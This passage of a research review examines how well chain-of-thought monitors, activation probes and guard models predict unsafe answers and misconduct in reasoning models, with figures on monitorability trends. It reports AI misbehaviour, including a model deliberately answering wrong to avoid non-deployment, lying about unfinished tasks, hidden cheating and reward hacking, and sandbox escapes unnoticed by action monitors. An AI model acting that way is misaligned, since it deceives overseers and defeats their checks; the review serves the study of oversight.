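The second row is a tougher standard than the random guesses that Chan and colleagues used as their baseline. If 27% of answers are safe, labelling every trace "safe" gives a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 1, so

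F1 = 2 × 0.27 × 1 / (0.27 + 1) ≈ 0.43

Compared with always predicting the same label, the traces improved the text monitors' predictions only a little. GPT-4.1-nano scored 5 to 12 points higher than this baseline, and ModernBERT scored clearly higher only on HarmBench. The probe scored 24 to 32 points higher.

The text classifiers did slightly worse as traces got longer, while the probe's F1 stayed near 70. This suggests that the cuts didn't put text monitors at a disadvantage, even though many partial traces stop before the model has reached a conclusion. A probe that had seen none of the trace scored about 50, roughly what GPT-4.1-nano and the judges scored after reading it.

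The comparison still favoured the probe. It was trained on activations from the model whose answers it had to predict, whereas the benchmarks' judges were trained to recognise harmful text rather than predict what would follow it. ModernBERT was the only text monitor the researchers fine-tuned for the task. They also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked this. A strong language model trained on the same traces might have come closer to the probe's performance.

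### What the human readers looked for

The human readers were seven computer science graduate students at Brown University, all familiar with language models. They labelled 60 traces. One group could study 100 labelled examples first, and the other received only instructions and an overview of refusals.

| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labelled examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 76% | 0.29 |
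| Without labelled examples | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 78% | 0.50 |

The F1 ranges overlap, so the examples may not have affected performance. Accuracies of 76% and 78% are also hardly better than labelling every answer "unsafe", which would be right up to 75% of the time in this data. Fleiss' κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its lower value in the first group suggests the examples led people to different rules instead of a shared, better one.

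Interviews after the test support this. Some annotators had relied on trace length, transition words or words such as "illegal", but reported that none of these cues consistently matched safe or unsafe answers. One spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a workable strategy. Another estimated that studying them properly would take at least 12 hours. The annotators all understood the traces, which were in coherent English, but had difficulty connecting their content to the answers that followed.

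A probe trained on the same 100 examples had the highest F1 of all the methods on the 60 traces, beating GPT-4.1 even with the examples in its prompt. But the test was small: if a quarter of the answers were safe, each F1 score depended on about 15 of them, and a couple of different judgements could change it by several points. Safety specialists might also read traces differently from graduate students.

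### How far the probe's lead extends

The probe also had the highest F1 on the other four models, but F1 depends on each method's cutoff between "safe" and "unsafe". The area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) avoids this by combining precision and recall across all cutoffs. The table compares the probe with the best-scoring text method on each measure, using StrongREJECT.

| Model | F1, best text method | F1, probe | PR-AUC, best text method | PR-AUC, probe |
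|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The probe has a clearly higher PR-AUC than the best text method for only two of the five models. It matches the best text method for two others and does worse for the distilled Llama model. For those three models, a judge reading the trace ranked the cases about as well as the probe or better, but its built-in cutoff suited a different task. Choosing the best of several text methods after the fact slightly overstates their performance, but part of the probe's advantage still seems to come from calibration. A developer could recalibrate a text classifier with a modest number of labelled traces.

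The probe worked with as few as 50 training examples, while a small neural network trained on the same activations failed to identify any safe answers when data was scarce.

Newer work confirms that probes can predict refusals, but it seldom compares them with a capable reader of the whole trace. For example, Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a text classifier that received only the first token.

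*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled 100 responses to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three chat models, so probes could not succeed merely by telling prompts apart. Probes on activations from four positions between the first and tenth tokens of the response distinguished compliance from refusal well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. This supports the claim that probes can predict which responses to the same prompt will comply. However, these models write no separate reasoning trace, and the first ten tokens of a reply often include words such as "I can't", so a text monitor might have done as well.

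It is also unclear how well the probes work on unfamiliar prompts. Chan and colleagues tested theirs on prompts held out from training, but these came from the same benchmarks as the training prompts. A probe could therefore depend on the topics or style of one benchmark and fail on a new kind of jailbreak. The comparison covered only refusals of harmful requests, in models whose developers had added mathematical and scientific reasoning without further safety training. It included no harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether the probe recognises an unnecessary refusal.

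### When the trace and the answer differ in safety

Monitoring traces for harmful content relies on the assumption that a harmful trace leads to a harmful answer. *Chain of Risk* names two ways this assumption fails. A leak is an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer, and an escape is a safe-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer. In one leak, GLM-Z1-9B was asked how to cook poison into food. Its trace covered doses, ways to mask the taste and how to avoid detection, but its answer refused the request and suggested a crisis line.

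The paper scores traces and answers on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe), and calls either one unsafe if it scores at least 4 on any principle. Across 15 models and about 41,000 prompts per model, traces had a higher average severity than answers in every model, but only by at most 0.028 points, because most responses raised little concern. These averages don't measure how often traces and answers differ enough to mislead a monitor.

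More concrete rates come from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a benchmark of 5,000 traces with their answers. Three language models labelled each trace and each answer separately, and the majority decided. They found 46% of traces and 45% of answers unsafe. These totals determine the difference between leaks and escapes:

unsafe traces = both unsafe + leaks = 46%

unsafe answers = both unsafe + escapes = 45%

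leaks − escapes = 1%

Leaks were therefore only slightly more common than escapes. But the totals would be the same whether there were 2% leaks and 1% escapes or 12% leaks and 11% escapes. A monitor that perfectly identified unsafe traces would mispredict 3% of the answers in the first case and 23% in the second. Some of the data also came from two models whose refusals had been deliberately suppressed, so the rates would differ in ordinary use.

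Real monitors also misjudge traces. Eighteen guard models, which developers train to detect unsafe content, had an average F1 of 66% on the traces, compared with 71% on the answers and 76% on the prompts. The best one, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reached 84% on traces, but missed 14% of the unsafe ones and flagged 16% of the safe ones. When the prompts used ciphers or other encodings, its F1 on traces fell to 39%, so guard models may also do poorly on other unfamiliar prompts. Traces ought to be most useful for encoded prompts, because the reasoning model may have to decode the request in writing.

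Leaks in a trace can do harm even if the answer is safe. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a test in which the model must not disclose a password unless the user already knows it. While checking the user's guess, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace, where anyone who could see the trace could read it, then correctly withheld it from the answer. The gap between the rates of harmful traces and harmful answers varied between the report's test sets, so a correction that works for one kind of request may not work for another.

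For forecasting, though, a leak is a false alarm, and an escape is the more dangerous error because the trace contains nothing for the monitor to flag. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for example, reports that under one jailbreak, DeepSeek-R1's traces had a toxicity score of 3.28 and its answers 4.19. The paper suggests that an attacker can lead a model through technical steps that look fairly neutral in the trace and become directly usable only in the answer. A monitor could miss this even if it judged the wording of the trace correctly.

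### A strong link between models

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much closer match between traces and answers. The researchers gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful requests and had GPT-4o divide each trace into short passages and label them. The share of a trace's tokens in directly harmful passages had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the risk level of the answers. The smallest distilled DeepSeek model had a harmful share of 41% and an average answer risk of 68 on a scale of 0 to 100. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2% and 4.

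This correlation is between averages for whole models. Models with more harmful traces also give more harmful answers, but this could be simply because some developers put more work into safety. A monitor has to predict which traces from a single model will lead to harmful answers. The link could be far weaker within one model, as the modest F1 scores of the harmfulness judges in Chan and colleagues' comparison suggest.

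Gao and colleagues also measured how well the risk in each trace matched the risk of its answer. The match was worse in models with riskier answers (a rank correlation of −0.92), which they interpret as a sign that risk rises sharply near the end of the trace. The match formula may explain part of this correlation. It converts both risks to numbers between 0 and 1 and subtracts their difference from 1. A long, entirely harmful trace gets nearly 1, but an answer rated 2 out of 3 for risk gets only 0.62, so their match is about 0.62 even though both are harmful. A clearly safe trace with a harmless answer has a match of at least 0.8. Models with many medium-risk answers would therefore have poor match scores even if risk were spread evenly through their traces.

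The subject of the request also mattered. In cybersecurity and privacy, models often recognised an attacker's intent and still gave the most practicable answers of any category. A text monitor that treated this recognition as a sign of a safe answer would do badly on these requests.

### Training a model to state its current answer

Much of the difficulty in predicting the answer comes from having to infer it from ordinary reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) instead trained models to write special cues in the trace. One cue introduces the model's current best answer, another marks further reasoning, and a third marks the end of the trace.

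To create the training data, they cut existing traces after each step and had the model answer immediately, much as Chan and colleagues did. They then inserted these answers into the original traces only where the answer had changed, and fine-tuned the model on the result. A monitor can read the model's current answer from such traces without interrupting it. Prompting and reinforcement learning both failed to produce traces like these. The fine-tuning did not harm performance, and Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

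The safety test used Hazardworld, a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach certain objects without breaking rules such as "avoid water". The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen3-8B, with its own reasoning switched off, as a monitor that classifies parts of the trace as leading to safe or unsafe actions. Its best F1 during training was 66% with cues and 49% without. The score with cues also fell as low as 12%, so the best result overstates how dependable the monitor was. The researchers concluded that neither version was reliable enough to deploy.

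A program that ignored the reasoning and checked each proposed action against rules learned from earlier runs did far better, with an F1 of 99.5%. If a trace ended in an unsafe action, the program substituted the latest safe action the model had proposed in that trace, or made the agent stay put if there was none. More than 80% of the traces that ended unsafely contained a safe proposal. The agent's success rate was 46% with or without the cues, and rose to 96% when the program used them. But the average reward before penalties for excessive violations fell from 4.64 to 3.99.

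The cues made the model's intention readable, but the gain in safety depended on an almost perfect check of short, simple actions. Answers to harmful requests are longer and much harder to judge, and the researchers acknowledge that their method suits answers short enough to fit inside the trace. A model could instead learn to state only whether it currently plans to help or refuse. A monitor would then not have to infer the plan, but it would still have to check whether the model follows it and whether a partly helpful answer is safe.

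## Can these features be used to monitor deployed models?

Most experiments on markers test whether a reader of the trace can predict a refusal. Developers of deployed models often don't need this prediction, because they can briefly hold back the final answer and check it directly. Guard models are also slightly better at judging answers than at judging traces. A prediction could still help developers avoid generating an answer they would block.

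The trace may be more useful for catching misconduct that the output doesn't show. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a test of cybersecurity knowledge in which the prompt warned the model that its developer would not deploy it if it had advanced knowledge. In its trace, the model reasoned about getting the question wrong on purpose and concluded, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Someone who saw only the answer would have taken it for an honest mistake.

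Markers of refusal would help little here, because the trace doesn't have to mention a harmful request or a safety rule. A monitor also can't infer the plan from the trace's length, so it has to interpret the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and reasoning.

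### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, published their tests in December 2025. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the model. A trace in French could contain everything relevant and still be useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. The researchers use three kinds of test:

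- Intervention tests change something in the model's input and check whether its behaviour changes. The monitor then has to say whether the change influenced the model. In one test, the researchers add the patient's own guess to a list of symptoms before the model makes a diagnosis.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. Experts found three for a physics question about the speed of a muon, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. A model that answers correctly almost certainly took one of these routes, so the monitor should find it in the trace.
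- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can label from the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's solution passes the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something. The monitor has to detect this from the trace, the actions or both.

The 13 evaluations cover flattery, bias, sabotage, cheating and ordinary problem-solving. None of them measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they complement the research on refusals but can't confirm it.

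The main score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

G-mean² is the true positive rate (TPR) multiplied by the true negative rate (TNR). TPR is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and TNR is how often it leaves alone a case that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues rejected F1 because it depends on how often a model misbehaves, which differs between models. If 90% of cases have the property, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 but a g-mean² of 0. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of the cases in each class always has a g-mean² of 0.98, but its F1 falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

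Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may behave the same way without the intervention. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must then account for at least this share of the hinted answers:

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

A monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the answers that match the hint. This standard can be lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint causes 94% of the matching answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks.

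The estimate also becomes unreliable when an intervention barely changes the model's behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a better way to filter out such cases. It also releases most of the datasets, so other developers can run the tests on their own models.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a simpler check that needs no labelled examples of misconduct. A language model scores traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). These scores could help a developer notice that a new model's traces have become cryptic or incomplete. They are less informative about refusals, since one sentence about the harm may justify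 a refusal even if it didn't influence the model's decision.

### What reading the trace adds

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions (including the final answer), or everything. Monitors that saw only the actions had middling scores. Those that saw only the trace did significantly better, and those that saw everything generally did best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that traces were more useful than actions in almost every setting.

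The advantage varied between the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to monitor through its trace but relatively easy to monitor through its actions. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, and they may have been better at reading traces from their own developer's models.

Some misconduct left little evidence in the trace. In one group of impossible tasks, a tool or an essential piece of information was missing, and the model could lie about having finished. Some traces gave no sign of the lie, probably because it took no planning. Monitors also did very badly at detecting flattery when a model judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. This fits the experiments with planted hints, in which traces often didn't mention subtle social pressures.

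In the other outcome-property tests, monitors rarely missed real misconduct. After some searching, the researchers found only misses that seemed to come from incorrect labels. False alarms were more common, though some of these also came from labelling problems, such as when a test counted a model's failed sabotage attempt as harmless.

### Longer traces are easier to monitor

Monitorability tended to rise with the length of the trace, whereas the results on length and refusals were mixed. These findings are compatible because a longer trace gives a monitor more text in which misconduct can appear but doesn't make misconduct less likely. The g-mean² score is designed not to depend on how often a model misbehaves, so even a perfect correlation between length and monitorability would not show that models with longer traces behave better.

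Developers still have the practical option of using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and compared them at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability a monitorability tax. The smaller model also needs more computation to answer. OpenAI did only one training run for each size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

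Asking a model for more reasoning may also change its answers. Three of the four open-weight models that Ri and colleagues tested complied with more harmful requests when they wrote a trace. For models like these three, longer reasoning could help a developer catch hidden misconduct but make ordinary refusals less reliable, so the developer would have to measure both effects.

### False alarms when unsafe answers are rare

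A monitor that does well in an experiment may be unusable in deployment because unsafe answers are much rarer there. Suppose a marker correctly classifies 88% of unsafe answers and 88% of safe ones, which is the top of the range for the first-token probes of Ri and colleagues. The table shows the marker's results on two sets of 100,000 answers.

| | Half of the answers are unsafe | One answer in a thousand is unsafe |
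|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 50,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 44,000 | 88 |
| Safe answers flagged | 6,000 | 11,988 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 88% | 0.7% |

If b is the share of answers that are unsafe, the general formula is

share of true alarms = (TPR × b) / [TPR × b + (1 − TNR) × (1 − b)]

The marker is equally accurate in both columns, with a g-mean² of 0.77. But more than 99% of its alarms in the second column are false, because that column has many more safe answers that it can wrongly flag. For half of those alarms to be true, the marker would have to wrongly flag only about 9 in every 10,000 safe answers, instead of 1,200.

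Unsafe answers are common in the datasets used in refusal studies, so those datasets are closer to the first column. The rate of unsafe answers in ordinary use depends on the product and its users, and one in a thousand is only an assumption. But the rate is likely to be far below 50%, so a balanced accuracy of 88% doesn't justify automatically blocking every flagged answer.

Monitors that read the whole trace may do better on ordinary traffic than their test scores suggest. Guan and colleagues didn't tune their monitors to a target rate of false alarms, and their tests contain many ambiguous cases. They also report, without giving figures, that false alarms have not been a major obstacle for similar monitors that look for deception in OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent.

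### What else a usable marker needs

A marker needs a cutoff that works across prompts and models. The share of safety text in a trace has no such cutoff, since refusals of complex jailbreaks contained less of it than compliant responses to simple ones. Small changes in the false alarm rate matter most where unsafe answers are rare. If a new kind of prompt raises that rate from 0.1% to 1%, the marker still classifies 99% of safe answers correctly, but reviewers have ten times as many false alarms to read. A developer would need to recheck the cutoff whenever the model or its users change.

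The marker should also give the developer new information. Experiments could test this by comparing a monitor given only the prompt and answer with one also given the trace. Guan and colleagues made a similar comparison for misconduct, but the main studies of refusal markers did not.

Outside researchers often can't check these findings on leading models. Guan and colleagues had to leave out the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 series because those models' interfaces provided only summaries of the reasoning. Only the developers, who can see the full traces, can establish whether markers found in open-weight models also work in their own.

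Markers also have to persist through training. In Google's accidental run, terms related to hacking became rarer while hacks that the trace didn't mention became more common. Guan and colleagues deliberately produced similar effects in models about the size of o4-mini. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because the traces became much shorter. It kept falling after their length stabilised, and some traces eventually consisted of a single filler word.

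Another model received a penalty for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible programming tasks, showed a drop, and it was small. The researchers suspect the effect was small because these topics rarely came up during training. Penalizing a few topics may therefore leave most of a model's reasoning readable, but an average over many tests could hide the loss of the one marker a developer relies on.

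### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

In late 2025, the evidence on ordinary training was fairly reassuring. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs, then stayed mostly steady except for a considerable dip halfway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely followed the length of the traces. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at that scale, but cautioned that they had studied only two runs.

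A year later, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grew more intelligent. Its study found that models were better at solving problems without writing any reasoning when pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Better text prediction is the goal of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this source of decline in monitorability. However, a model's ability to solve problems without a trace is an imperfect proxy for how hard it is to monitor.

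Direct tests also suggest that newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models on the company's standard evaluations. According to The Stack, AISI tested Astra independently and also found it more opaque than its predecessors.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published a wider study of the models it had tested before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the study Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the best of the models AISI had tested earlier managed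 only problems that would take about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure using a broader set of tasks. It estimates that Astra's success rate without a trace falls to half on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

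These results weaken the argument from necessity, that a model must write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough. As a model becomes able to do harder tasks without a trace, fewer kinds of serious misconduct depend on one. This matters less for plainly harmful requests, since refusing them probably never required much written reasoning.

Recent models are also better at controlling what their traces contain when instructed to, an ability that OpenAI had found surprisingly weak in March 2026. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

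If traces become less informative, developers will have to rely more on monitoring actions, which may also be getting harder. AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer unnamed model. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the runs for Mythos 5.2. AISI tested a pre-release version of that model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. It never read the traces, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have helped.

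Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, developers would have weaker evidence that the models are safer, and could take longer to notice a remaining failure.

### Triage, combined monitoring and audits

An imperfect marker is probably best used for triage, to choose which answers deserve a closer look. In the illustration with one unsafe answer in a thousand, the marker flags 12,076 of 100,000 answers (about 12%), including 88 of the 100 unsafe ones. A slower, more accurate monitor then has to check only the flagged answers.

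If a second check were also right 88% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the marker's, about 5% of the answers that both flag would be unsafe. A third such check would raise this to 28%, but all three would flag only 68 of the 100 unsafe answers. In practice, checks that read the same trace would often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its own models. Activation probes form the first layer, model-based reviewers and investigators form the layers above, and people respond to what they find. Even if a probe is no more accurate than a text monitor, it has an advantage for this kind of triage because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

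Traces can also be one of several signals used for monitoring. Guan and colleagues found a few cases during training in which text in the final response, apparently written to impress the grader, also fooled the monitor. A monitor given only the trace would not have received that text. They suggest studying how far different monitors' errors offset each other, to learn how much combining monitors would help. Korbak and colleagues recommend using trace monitoring alongside other safety methods because it is imperfect and may not last.

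A simple marker adds less to a combination of monitors than a probe or a record of actions does, because a capable language model that reads the whole trace already has access to its length, cited rules and opening sentence. Counting these features separately takes little compute and might still be useful as a check on the model, for instance if the two sets of results suddenly start to differ.

Developers can spend more time on each trace when they audit past cases. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the trace that the model wrote before it replied. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned little. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply, so the new traces contained information that the models left out of their replies. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

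Only counting flagged traces would be a poor way to audit for rare misconduct. If the share of unsafe answers in the illustration doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the marker would flag 12,152 answers in 100,000 instead of 12,076. Chance would typically move the count by about 100, so the developer could easily miss the change. Reading a sample of the flagged cases would be much more informative. Counts are more useful when the behaviour is common, as reward hacking can be during training, if the developer also checks the outcomes.

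### Traces as the only evidence of safety

A trace without warning signs is weak evidence that a model is safe. In AISI's tests for cheating, where a model gets its result by unauthorised or unintended means, every model tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the trace, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the trace is the main clue that something is wrong.

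The evidence for other monitoring methods is also incomplete. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says many of them are new and researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are. Adding them to a trace monitor should reduce the number of unnoticed failures, but nobody yet knows by how much.

Warning signs deserve more weight than their absence. A stated plan to cheat is a good reason to stop the model and investigate, but a trace without one is only weak evidence that the answer is safe. Even in the illustration, where the marker is fairly accurate, it misses 12 of the 100 unsafe answers, and a developer who relied on it alone would send all 12 to users.
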